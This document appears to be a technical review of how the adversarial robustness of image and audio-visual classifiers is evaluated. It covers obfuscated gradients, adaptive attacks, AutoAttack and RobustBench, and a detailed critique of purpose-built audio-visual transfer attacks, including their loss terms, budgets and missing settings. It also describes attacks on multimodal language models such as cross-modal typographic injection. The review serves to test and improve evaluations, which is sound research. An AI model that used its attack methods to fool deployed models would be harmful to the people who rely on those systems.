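The same effect has made real defences look stronger than they were. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that made uncertified claims of white-box robustness. Seven of the nine defences depended on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Some included a step like the rounding above. Others added randomness, so that a gradient computed on one run was unreliable for the next, or repeated a computation so many times that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits that each paper had set for the attacker.

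Thermometer encoding is a defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes only when the pixel value crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The developers designed an attack for this encoding and trained a model on the resulting adversarial examples. The model kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR10 under the same attack, which could change each pixel value by at most 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute predictions but a continuous approximation of it to compute gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, without any encoding, kept 47% under the same limit. The model with the encoding did worse because it had learned to resist only the weaker attack.

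Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off some of a network's units each time the network runs. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random runs at every step of an iterative attack and reduced accuracy to 0%. They could not reduce accuracy below the figure that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training.

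By 2020 nearly every paper on a new defence included an adaptive attack, which is one designed against that particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the claimed accuracy of all of them. Most added no robustness over a baseline model. The re-tests used known techniques, and the final attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake was to reuse, unchanged, an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues call the problem "methodological rather than technical" and conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

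### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein wanted to know how much an attack could achieve without being tuned to each defence. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its loss.

A long step can overshoot a good perturbation, and a very short one makes little progress. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

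The trouble with cross-entropy is that its gradient depends on the model's probabilities. If the correct class has a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient is zero. Suppose the final scores for a clip are 5 for "dog barking", 3 for "playing guitar" and 1 for "playing drums". The probability of the dog is about 0.87, and PGD has a gradient to follow. Multiply every score in the model by 1,000 and all its labels stay the same, but the probability becomes 1 and the gradient disappears. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

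DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. For the dog clip the result is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change it. The result is positive only when the model predicts the wrong class.

The choice of loss can greatly change how robust a model appears. One CIFAR10 model labelled 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, so the model appeared almost immune to attack. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and five random restarts lowered its accuracy to 44.50%.

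AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the model's scores, so it works even when the gradient is broken.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models whose output involves no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, it was 0.03 points higher. All nine randomised defences they tested also scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

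Twenty-five of these models used the same dataset, CIFAR10, and the same budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), so one can compare their ranking before and after:

| Model | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reported figure | 68.7% | 36.45% | 1st to 17th |
| Second highest | 66.9% | 26.93% | 2nd to 22nd |
| Third highest | 62.5% | 59.53% | 3rd to 1st |
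| Mądry and colleagues' PGD training | 47.04% | 44.04% | 17th to 10th |

Some developers had used only part of the test set, but that could hardly explain drops of 30 or 40 points. Someone choosing a defence from the published figures would have picked one less robust than the PGD training of 2017.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, a fixed attack. Croce and colleagues set the datasets and budgets and run AutoAttack themselves on each submitted model. The latest version of their paper reports more than 120 evaluations. They exclude models that have zero gradients, make random predictions, or run an optimisation for every input, because no standard attack tests these reliably. Using a fixed attack also encourages developers to build defences that happen to defeat it, so the leaderboard accepts results from other attacks and shows the lowest known accuracy next to AutoAttack's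 figure.

One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues examined keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input make the model's output jump. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. Within AutoAttack, Square Attack did much better than the three attacks that use gradients, which suggested that the gradients were unreliable. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

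This is still a common way to evaluate image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary image models, describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness, with AutoAttack as its test. Research on multimodal language models has concentrated on images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) catalogues 65 studies in detail, of which 58 involve images or video, nine involve audio and four specifically target video.

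### Signs that an attack has failed

The true robust accuracy is usually unknown, but some results are impossible if the attack has found the best perturbation. Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. recommend checking for these results.

If FGSM fools a model more often than an iterative attack with the same access and budget, the iterative attack probably got stuck. It is equally suspicious when a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, because an attacker who knows the model's parameters can also use any adversarial example made without them. In the thermometer paper, examples made on another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. The paper's own results therefore showed that 80% overstated the model's robustness.

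A third check is to increase the perturbation budget. Every perturbation allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.06, so a larger budget can't make the best attack less effective. With pixels between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every frame the same plain grey, so a model that sees only the frame can't do better than chance. If its accuracy levels off well above chance as the budget grows, the attack is too weak.

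Carlini and colleagues also suggest doubling the number of attack steps. If the success rate goes up, the original attack had not finished. They warn that passing such checks doesn't prove an evaluation sound, and that completely ineffective defences may well pass them all.

The audio-visual results are mixed on these checks. Tian and Xu's PGD attack did more harm than FGSM in all three comparisons on Kinetics-Sounds, as it should. But they ranked fusion methods using FGSM alone, and Carlini and colleagues advise against relying only on that attack. In Li and colleagues' frequency experiment, a restricted attack beat an unrestricted one, which is the same kind of warning sign as an attack becoming less effective with a larger budget.

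Zhang and colleagues report two of these signs in their experiments. First, I-FGSM did not always beat FGSM, even in white-box attacks. This would not be surprising in a transfer attack, but in a white-box attack the surrogate and the target are the same model. Second, examples made on seven models together fooled the eighth more often than white-box attacks did. They take this to mean that the models attend to similar parts of the data. That may be true, but an attacker with access to the eighth model could have used the same examples, so at least some of the white-box attacks must have stopped short of the best perturbation. Zhang and colleagues use generic methods like I-FGSM as baselines for their own, though most of their comparisons concern transfer, where this warning matters less.

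### What is left for a stronger attack to find

PGD already reduces the accuracy of undefended audio-visual models to almost zero, so a stronger attack would add very little on those models at the same perturbation budgets.

Defended models, by contrast, still score well above zero under attack. If a defended model gets 45% of clips right under PGD, that result could overstate its robustness by up to 45 points, and the image results show that errors of 30 points or more do occur. A weak attack can also undermine adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences made adversarial training less effective than using it alone, because the attack used in training did not reliably find adversarial examples.

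A stronger attack can also reveal differences between undefended models if the budget is small. Suppose the smallest perturbation that changes a clip's label has size 0.004, but PGD finds one only at 0.01. Both PGD and a perfect attack succeed at a budget of 0.06, but only the perfect attack succeeds at 0.005, so an evaluation with PGD at that budget would count the clip as robust. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets, which would show such differences even if every attack reduces accuracy to zero at large budgets.

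Transfer attacks can overstate robustness the most. Zhang and colleagues used FGSM on one surrogate model and fooled it up to 78.3% of the time, but the same examples fooled the other seven models only 31.7% of the time on average. This result, too, is only an upper bound on robustness, because an attacker who knows equally little about the target might choose a better surrogate or method.

### Would better-tuned generic attacks be enough?

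A stronger attack does not always have to be purpose-built. Croce and Hein improved PGD without using anything specific to images. Across 43 defended models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the most effective of their standard PGD variants, which used momentum, with the cross-entropy loss. Switching to the DLR loss lowered this to 50.47%, and also using Auto-PGD lowered it to 48.53%. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that searches for better combinations of AutoAttack's components, so some of the remaining tuning can also be automated.

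Generic methods can also be made to transfer better. When Zhang and colleagues made FGSM examples on seven models together instead of one, the average success rate reached up to 79.9% against the models that fuse by concatenation. This was an easy case, though, because all eight models combine the same few encoders and fusion methods, so the seven surrogates included every component of the target.

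Tramèr and colleagues give a further reason to try the generic options first. They advise against adding extra terms to an attack's loss unless necessary, and they want a higher loss always to mean a stronger attack. A term that rewards disagreement between sound and picture can break that rule. If a perturbation makes the two streams disagree more but leaves every class probability unchanged, the loss rises while the model still gives the right label. This argument is strongest for white-box attacks, since an extra term may still help an attack transfer.

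Adapting AutoAttack to two streams would take some work. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation, so adapting it would mean deciding how a 0.01 change in the waveform compares with a 0.01 change in a pixel. Square Attack changes square patches of an image, which a waveform doesn't have. Auto-PGD would need a rule for whether the two step sizes shrink together. These are practical decisions, and none requires a term for timing or agreement.

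Some defences would still need an attack designed for them. Yang and colleagues' defence looks for the input that is inconsistent with the others. An adaptive attack on it would probably have to make the altered stream consistent with the clean ones, so an attack that makes the streams less consistent could be the wrong test.

Zhang and colleagues list FGSM, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and two methods designed for transfer between image models, MIG and PAM, as baselines, but not Auto-PGD or AutoAttack. A fair white-box comparison would test their attacks and Auto-PGD, with the DLR loss and several restarts, on the same defended models with the same number of gradient computations. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether a purpose-built attack beats I-FGSM because it exploits timing and the match between the audio and visual streams, or just because it searches better.

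## Attacks that use timing and the match between sound and picture

At the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2025, Zhang and colleagues presented two purpose-built attacks, designed mainly to transfer between models. The temporal invariance attack (TIA) adds a loss term that measures how much a model's features vary over the clip. The modality misalignment attack (MMA) adds one that measures how similar the sound features are to the picture features. A combined attack (TMA) uses both terms. On Kinetics-Sounds, the combined attack made eight models mislabel 95.2% of clips on average, well above the rate for the generic attacks. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the two terms, because the attack also transforms its inputs, which could explain much of it.

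### Masking parts of a clip

Zhang and colleagues began by measuring how much of a clip a model needs. They trained a model that encodes the picture with VGG and the sound with AlexNet, both image networks, and fuses the two by sum. They then masked a random share of the time steps, up to 30%, in the picture, the sound or both.

The model still labelled at least half of the clips correctly when less than 20% was masked. Masking the picture lowered accuracy by 12.3 points more than masking the same share of the sound, so this model, like Li and colleagues' model, has a modality bias towards the picture. Masking both streams at the same moments did more harm than masking them at different moments. This makes sense because if a dog's bark is missing from the sound, frames of the dog barking still give the model some evidence of the event, unless they are masked too.

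The next experiment used masking to improve an attack. The surrogate had the same two encoders but fused by concatenation. Plain FGSM examples made on it fooled the other seven models 31.7% of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues then made several copies of each clip, masked random parts of each copy and used all the copies to compute the gradient. A perturbation that exploits a detail of one frame gains nothing from the copies in which that frame is masked, so the combined gradient favours changes that work on many versions of the clip. The largest gains in average success on the seven models were:

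| Stream masked during gradient calculation | Largest gain |
|---|---|
| Sound | 3.8 points |
| Picture | 9.3 points |
| Both | 13.8 points |

Masking both streams raised the success rate to 45.5% at best. Masking too much lowered it again because the copies lost too much information. The gain from masking both streams is close to the sum of the separate gains (13.1 points), so there is little sign that the streams interact here. Masking them at the same moments rather than at different ones changed the success rate by no more than 1.5 points.

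Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can exploit a clip's redundancy over time. They may be right, but the gain could also come from combining gradients from several altered copies of the input, which makes image attacks transfer better too. A control experiment could use the same number of copies but add random noise to them or mask patches within each frame. If that raised the success rate just as much, the gain would come from having varied copies, not from timing.

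The starting figure of 31.7% is also hard to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues' definition of success doesn't exclude clips that the model already got wrong. Tian and Xu's model mislabelled 27.6% of unaltered Kinetics-Sounds clips. If the eight models here have a similar error rate, and those clips count as successes, plain FGSM hardly transferred.

### The temporal invariance attack

The idea behind the temporal attack is that some features of a clip last, such as the dog's shape, while others belong to one moment, such as a blur in a single frame. Zhang and colleagues expect different models to rely on the same lasting features, so a perturbation aimed at those should transfer better. The attack works as follows:

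1. Add the current perturbation to both streams.
2. Transform the result by scaling, masking, blurring or mixing, in one stream or both.
3. Run the two encoders and take their features at each time step.
4. Average the features at each time step, which gives one number per step for the sound and one for the picture.
5. Compute the variance of each series of numbers over time, and add the two variances.

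In symbols, the term is

L_R = Var over t of [ mean of f_a(T_a(x_a + δ_a))(t) ] + Var over t of [ mean of f_v(T_v(x_v + δ_v))(t) ]

where T_a and T_v are the transformations and t is the time step. The attack subtracts L_R from the loss it is maximising, so it prefers perturbations that keep the average feature steady. The paper's introduction describes the attack as "introducing inconsistencies across consecutive frames", which is the opposite of what the formula rewards. The later description, in which the perturbations are coherent across frames, fits the formula.

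For example, a clip might have three time steps, with two features per step from each encoder. If the sound features under some perturbation are (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 2), their averages are 1, 2 and 3. The mean of these averages is 2 and their squared distances from it are 1, 0 and 1, so the variance is 2/3, or about 0.67. If the picture features are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), their averages are all 2, so the variance is zero and L_R is about 0.67.

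The picture features in this example change at every step, but the term doesn't measure this because it averages them first. Real encoders produce hundreds of features, so changes can cancel out in many more ways. If the aim is to find features that last, a more natural method would be to compute the variance of each feature separately and add the results. Each of the two picture features above would then have a variance of 0.67. The averaged version is a looser constraint, and a perturbation can satisfy it while disturbing quite different features from frame to frame.

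The masking experiment supports step 2 of the attack, since masking is one of the transformations. It doesn't test the variance term, because the FGSM attack in that experiment had no such term.

### The modality misalignment attack

The second attack builds on the small difference between masking the two streams at the same moments and masking them at different moments. Zhang and colleagues take this difference as a sign that a perturbation transfers less well when the changes in the two streams match. They hypothesize that "lower semantic correlation leads to higher adversarial audio-visual transferability".

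To test it, they measured the cosine similarity between the sound and picture features of adversarial examples. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The examples came from four generic attacks on the surrogate from the masking experiment:

| Attack | Average success on seven unseen models | Cosine similarity of sound and picture features |
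|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 30.2% | 49.3% |
| FGSM | 31.7% | 47.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 53.1% | 35.2% |
| NI-FGSM | 54.8% | 34.9% |

The attacks that transferred better also left the two streams less similar. The misalignment attack therefore lowers the similarity on purpose, with the term

L_M = (f_a · f_v) / (‖f_a‖₂ ‖f_v‖₂)

where f_a and f_v are the feature vectors of the perturbed sound and picture. In the three-step example, averaging over time gives (3, 1) for the sound and (2, 2) for the picture. The dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8, the lengths are about 3.16 and 2.83, and L_M is about 0.89.

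The formula printed in the paper instead has the denominator ‖f_a · f_v‖₂, which is the size of the dot product itself. For the example, that gives 8 divided by 8, which is 1. Any pair of vectors gives 1 or −1 (or an undefined value if the dot product is zero), so the gradient is zero and the term can't guide a search. Reading the dot as multiplication position by position doesn't fix the formula, because the result would be a list of numbers instead of a single one. The formula is almost certainly a misprint, since the text calls the measure cosine similarity and the printed version could not have produced values such as 47.6%. The third version of the paper still contains it, and there appears to be no public code that would show what Zhang and colleagues ran.

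### The combined loss

The combined attack adds both terms to the ordinary classification loss, L_cls, and maximises

J = L_cls − λ₁ L_R − λ₂ L_M

within the perturbation budgets. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. At every iteration the attacker transforms the current clip, computes J on the surrogate, and uses the gradient to change the sound and the picture.

The weights matter a great deal. Suppose the attacker can choose between the perturbation from the example and a second one that gives steadier features but a lower classification loss:

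| | First perturbation | Second perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound features at the three steps | (2, 0), (3, 1), (4, 2) | (4, 0), (4, 0), (4, 0) |
| Picture features at the three steps | (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) | (1, 3), (1, 3), (1, 3) |
| L_cls | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| L_R | 0.67 | 0 |
| L_M | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| J if both weights are 1 | 0.74 | 1.68 |
| J if both weights are 0.1 | 2.14 | 1.97 |

With both weights at 1, the attack selects the second perturbation, which has a lower loss on the surrogate but is meant to fool other models more often. With both weights at 0.1, it selects the first, as an attack without the extra terms would. Zhang and colleagues don't report the values of λ₁ and λ₂, so readers can't tell from the paper how strongly the two terms affected the search. They also don't report the perturbation budgets or the step size.

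The misalignment term has precedents in attacks on models that combine images with text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that those attacks also deal with the alignment of two inputs, but list three differences: their own attack targets classification, while image-text attacks usually target retrieval (such as finding the picture that fits a caption); it works on the model's output instead of its internal features; and it uses the redundancy of video, while image-text attacks change still images. The second difference is doubtful, because L_R and L_M are both computed from the encoders' features. The variance term is more distinctive, because a still image has no time steps.

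### Transfer among eight related models

The eight models used encoders from AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, three families of convolutional image networks. The paper is inconsistent about which encoders handled picture and which handled sound. Its first experiments use VGG and ResNet for the picture and AlexNet and ResNet for the sound, but its later description of the setup swaps the two pairs. The model names in the main results mostly follow the later description.

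Two of the baselines, MIG and PAM, are newer image attacks. MIG combines momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a plain image to the real one, and PAM computes gradients on varied versions of the image. Zhang and colleagues generated each attack's examples on one model and tested them on all eight.

On Kinetics-Sounds, the combined attack succeeded 95.2% of the time on average across all eight models. Including the surrogate makes little difference to this average, because even if the surrogate got every clip wrong, the other seven models averaged about 94.5%. The temporal attack beat PAM by 15.7 points. The paper also reports a further improvement of 5.2 points but doesn't say clearly what improved. If this is the gain from combining the two attacks, the temporal attack alone succeeded about 90% of the time and PAM about 74%.

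The appendix repeats the test on MIT-MUSIC, with a surrogate that uses AlexNet for the picture and ResNet for the sound and fuses by concatenation:

| Attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| Best of the earlier attacks | 85.1% |
| Misalignment attack | 93.7% |
| Temporal attack | 95.2% |
| Combined attack | 97.1% |

Zhang and colleagues used all 685 videos, duets included, and held back a fifth (about 137) for testing. The combined attack's 12-point lead over the earlier attacks amounts to about 16 videos per model. Its lead over the temporal attack is less than two points, or two to three videos, so this test can't really show that combining the terms is better than using one.

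These success rates may include clips that the models already got wrong, but they are high enough that this hardly matters. Even if the models got a quarter of the clips wrong before any attack, an average above 95% means that most of the others changed label too. If every method had the same budgets, those budgets can't have been enormous, or FGSM would have done far more damage.

The average over the seven target models is probably higher than it would be for an unrelated model, because most of the targets resemble the surrogate. For any surrogate in this set, one target has the same two encoder designs and differs only in its fusion, four share one encoder design, and two share neither. Zhang and colleagues noticed that examples transfer more easily between similar models, such as the MIT-MUSIC surrogate and the model that differs from it only in fusing by sum. None of the eight models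 uses a transformer, the type of network behind most recent large models. Outside this set, Zhang and colleagues tried the attack only on VideoLLaMA2, a language model that answers questions about video and sound.

When Zhang and colleagues made adversarial examples on seven models together and used them to attack the eighth, all three new attacks scored 100%, compared with FGSM's best average of 79.9%. As with FGSM, the overlap between the surrogates and the target made this easy, and because the three attacks tied, the result can't be used to rank them.

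### Did the generic attacks get a fair test?

The generic attacks may have done badly partly because of how Zhang and colleagues ran them. Even in their white-box attacks, I-FGSM did not always beat single-step FGSM, although Tian and Xu's results suggest that taking several steps should help a lot.

An iterative attack can fall behind FGSM if its steps are too short. With a budget of 0.03, FGSM moves every pixel by 0.03 at once, while ten steps of 0.001 can move a pixel by at most 0.01, a third of the budget. If the steps are too long, the values jump between the edges of the budget and never settle. The same step size would cause the same problem in MI-FGSM, MIG and PAM. Recording the surrogate's loss after each step, and how much of the budget each attack used, would show whether either problem occurred.

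I-FGSM normally does poorly in transfer attacks, though, as Dong and colleagues' image results showed. Zhang and colleagues also found that I-FGSM transferred worse with more iterations on a surrogate that combined AlexNet and VGG encoders by concatenation. Momentum helped, but MI-FGSM also got worse after enough iterations. PAM's varied inputs helped only to some extent, and the new attacks kept their advantage.

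Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that the generic attacks overfit to the surrogate and also get stuck in a local optimum that the new terms help them escape. These are different problems, because an attack that overfits reaches a high loss on the surrogate but fails on other models, while a stuck attack has a low loss on the surrogate too. If the problem is overfitting, the two terms would be working as their designers intended, but if the attacks are stuck, a better step size or a few random restarts might work just as well.

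The results for momentum are also hard to reconcile. In the table of similarities above, adding momentum to I-FGSM raised the transfer rate from 30.2% to 53.1%. In the main experiments, with a surrogate that sums AlexNet and VGG features, MI-FGSM did 2.3 points worse than FGSM's 31.5%. For models that concatenate their features, the gain was apparently only 3.6 points. Different encoders might explain some of this variation, but momentum may also be sensitive to its settings, which the paper doesn't report tuning. NI-FGSM, which transferred best of the four methods in the table, is missing from the main comparison.

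A fairer test would give a generic attack the same input transformations as the new attacks. In the masking experiment, transformation alone gave FGSM up to 13.8 extra points, close to the 15.7 points by which the temporal attack beat PAM. The figures come from different experiments, so one can't subtract them, but the transformations might explain most of the advantage. PAM also varies its inputs, but it was designed for images and doesn't mask moments in time.

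Four runs would separate the two explanations: MI-FGSM alone, MI-FGSM with the transformations, MI-FGSM with the variance and similarity terms, and MI-FGSM with both. Each run should use the same budgets and the same number of gradient computations, since an attack that processes ten copies of a clip per step does about ten times as much computation as one that processes a single copy. The paper's ablations vary the number of iterations and the settings of its training method, but not these parts of the attack. Without such a comparison, the results support the claim that the full attack transfers well among these eight models, but they don't show that the variance term or the similarity term is responsible.

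### Does disagreement between the streams cause transfer?

The evidence for the misalignment hypothesis is a correlation across four attacks. The more often an attack transfers, the lower it leaves the similarity between sound and picture. A perfect ranking like this would occur by chance about once in 24 times. However, the correlation mostly reflects a difference between two pairs of attacks. FGSM and I-FGSM, which have no momentum, transfer about 30% of the time and leave the similarity near 48%. The two attacks with momentum transfer about 54% of the time and leave it at 35%. Differences within each pair are at most 1.7 points. Momentum might move the features of both streams further from their original values, which would both improve transfer and lower the similarity.

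The misalignment attack is better evidence, because it lowers the similarity deliberately. It succeeded 93.7% of the time on MIT-MUSIC, compared with 85.1% for the best earlier attack. This would be a good reason to think that disagreement causes transfer if the two attacks differed only in the similarity term, but they may also differ in their input transformations. The combined loss applies these transformations to every term, and it isn't clear whether the misalignment attack used them when it ran alone.

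In a model that concatenates its features, cosine similarity is also an unreliable measure of whether the sound and the picture have the same meaning, because it depends on the order in which the network stores its features. The first sound feature has no particular connection to the first picture feature. For example, the sound features (2, 0, 1) and the picture features (1, 3, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.28. If the first two outputs of the sound encoder are swapped, along with the weights that the final layer applies to them, the model makes the same prediction for every clip. But the sound features become (0, 2, 1), and the similarity rises to 0.85.

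The objection applies to the surrogate behind the table of similarities, because it fuses the two streams by concatenation. Its encoders usually produce features that are zero or positive, and two long lists of unrelated positive numbers can easily have a similarity of about 0.5. A similarity of 47.6% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the two streams partly agree. A drop in similarity may still reflect how an attack changes the features, but the term "semantic correlation" overstates what is being measured.

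A model that fuses by sum doesn't have this problem. It applies the same weights to both streams, so reordering one stream's features would change its predictions. But here the similarity term can work against the classification loss. Suppose the attack wants to raise the score for "playing guitar" above the score for "dog barking". The gap between the two scores is

(w_guitar − w_dog) · (f_a + f_v)

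where w_guitar and w_dog are the final layer's weights for the two classes (the constant terms don't affect the argument). If the lengths of f_a and f_v are fixed, this gap is largest when both vectors point in the direction of w_guitar − w_dog. Their cosine similarity is then 1, the value that the misalignment term penalises most. On the surrogate, therefore, the two streams do the most damage when they agree on the same wrong answer. Pushing them apart could still help on other models, if it breaks a match that those models rely on, but it has a cost.

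*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested a different kind of attack, which inserts misleading words into the picture and sound of clips, and found it more effective when the words in both streams agreed. When both streams pointed to the same wrong answer, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that processes text, images, sound and video, gave that answer to 83.13% of the questions about the picture. When they pointed to different wrong answers, the model gave the one from the picture 57.59% of the time and the one from the sound 20.51% of the time. Some of the gap arises because conflicting words split the errors between two answers. The loss of accuracy is a fairer comparison, and it was only slightly larger when the words agreed. Accuracy fell by 60.25 points with matching words and 56.12 with conflicting words for questions about the picture, and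 by 33.54 and 29.89 points respectively for questions about the sound.

This suggests that disagreement between the audio and visual streams is not an advantage in general. It doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, who make slight changes to the input and count any wrong label as a success. Here, the inserted words are meant to be read or heard, and the attack is designed to produce a particular answer.

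Reversing the sign of λ₂ would be an easy way to test the hypothesis. The attack would then make the sound and picture features more similar, while keeping the same transformations, budgets and number of steps. If transfer got worse, that would support the idea that disagreement between the features matters. If transfer improved about as much as with the original sign, the term would be helping for some other reason, perhaps by keeping the search from fitting the surrogate too closely.

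### Replication and later work

No independent group appears to have replicated these results. Wen and colleagues mention the two attacks in one sentence of their survey, as a way to evaluate the stability of audio-visual models, but don't re-test them. The publication list of Zeliang Zhang, the paper's first author, included no code for it as of May 2026. Zhang is a main contributor to TransferAttack, a software framework for transfer attacks on image classifiers. A similar framework for audio-visual models would let other groups check the missing settings and run the comparisons above.

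Most later attacks on models that take both sound and video use a different approach. *SoundBreak* (2026), for example, changes only the sound given to models that combine audio, video and language. Its perturbations transferred poorly between the three models it tested, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported success rates above 90% among their eight models. The attacks are too different to compare directly, but *SoundBreak*'s result is a reason not to expect rates that high between models that share less of their design.

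## Budgets, scores and test conditions for two inputs

An attack result depends on settings, and Zhang and colleagues do not report several of theirs. Testing a model with two inputs requires more choices than testing an image classifier, such as how to compare a change in the sound with a change in the picture, and how to score a model that barely uses one of the inputs. Some of these choices can reverse a comparison between two models.

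### Equal budgets are not equally noticeable

Tian and Xu set both ε_a and ε_v to 0.06 in their joint attacks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this allows a change of about 15 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. If the waveform runs from −1 to 1, it allows a hiss that is easier to hear in a quieter clip.

Engineers compare the two with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), measured in decibels:

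SNR = 20 · log₁₀( RMS of the sound / RMS of the perturbation )

RMS, the root mean square, is the square root of the average squared reading and measures how strong a sound is. At 0 dB the perturbation is as strong as the sound, and every 20 dB above that makes it ten times weaker. FGSM moves every reading by the full budget, so the RMS of its perturbation is simply ε_a (apart from any clipping). This gives:

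| RMS of the original sound | SNR at ε_a = 0.06 | SNR at ε_a = 0.006 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (loud) | 14.0 dB | 34.0 dB |
| 0.1 | 4.4 dB | 24.4 dB |
| 0.01 (quiet) | −15.6 dB | 4.4 dB |

In the quiet clip, a perturbation of 0.06 is six times as strong as the sound. The same budget might go unnoticed under a drum solo but drown out someone shuffling cards, so a fixed ε_a isn't comparable even between clips.

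Tian and Xu call their perturbations imperceptible in both streams. The changes are hard to see in the altered frames they print, but they report no listening test. They also don't say which scale their budget of 0.06 refers to. Image models usually rescale pixel values before the first layer, typically by dividing them by about 0.22. If the budget applies after this step, 0.06 is only about 0.013 on the original scale, or three brightness steps instead of 15.

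*SoundBreak* measures audible change more directly. It uses a version of the SNR that is unaffected by overall volume, and applies LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, to spectrograms. It describes perturbations with an SNR above 0 dB and an LPIPS of at most 0.08 as low distortion. The SNR limit is generous because it allows noise almost as strong as the sound. LPIPS was trained on people's judgements of photographs, so it is unclear what 0.08 means to a listener.

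A benchmark could make clips more comparable by fixing the SNR and letting ε_a vary with the clip. At a minimum of 30 dB, for example, ε_a would be about 3% of the clip's RMS, which is 0.003 for a clip with an RMS of 0.1 and 0.0003 for one with an RMS of 0.01. A fixed SNR wouldn't establish which change to the picture is as noticeable as a given hiss. That would require playing altered and unaltered clips to people and recording the level at which they begin to notice a difference in each stream. Neither Tian and Xu nor Zhang and colleagues report such a test.

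### A grid of budgets

There is no agreed way to compare the size of a change to the audio with the size of a change to the video, so the safest option is to test many combinations of the two budgets. A grid can show the results, with the audio budget ε_a along one side and the video budget ε_v along the other. Cells where only one budget is zero are one-input attacks, and cells where both are above zero are joint attacks.

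Tian and Xu's results, taken together with their supplement, already fill part of such a grid for their undefended model on Kinetics-Sounds:

| ε_a | ε_v | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72.42% | 72.42% |
| 0.06 | 0 | 36.40% | 11.18% |
| 0.12 | 0 | 33.38% | 3.87% |
| 0 | 0.06 | 26.35% | 9.63% |
| 0 | 0.12 | 15.08% | 1.55% |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 8.18% | 0.32% |

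Doubling the sound budget lowers accuracy by only three points under FGSM, but it removes about two-thirds of the remaining accuracy under the momentum attack. The momentum result shows that the model has no lasting resistance to changes in the sound and that FGSM makes poor use of the extra budget. The pattern is the same on MIT-MUSIC, where doubling the sound budget under FGSM reduced the number of correctly classified videos by two out of 104, while doubling the picture budget reduced it by 21.

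The table is also weak evidence that one stream is more vulnerable than the other. At 0.06, the picture looks ten points weaker than the sound under FGSM, but the gap is less than two points under the momentum attack. If ε_a were a tenth as large, to make the hiss less obvious, attacking the sound might do far less damage than attacking the picture.

Testing at a single budget can lead to the wrong answer to Tian and Xu's main question, whether a second input helps. They plotted accuracy for budgets from 0 to 0.012. The audio-visual model is more accurate than the vision-only model on unaltered clips, but its accuracy falls below that of the vision-only model as the perturbation of the sound grows. Adding sound would therefore seem to make a model more robust in a test at one very small budget, but less robust in a test at one larger budget.

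These plots use equal budgets for joint attacks, so they cover only the edges and diagonal of the grid. The remaining cells matter when an attacker can change one stream more freely than the other. Someone who plays a sound near a microphone may have a large audio budget and no access to the camera, while someone who uploads an edited file can change both streams.

Zhang and colleagues do not report separate figures for one-input attacks in their main results. They found in a masking test that one model relied mostly on the picture, so it would be useful to know how much of the new attacks' lead remains when they can change only the sound.

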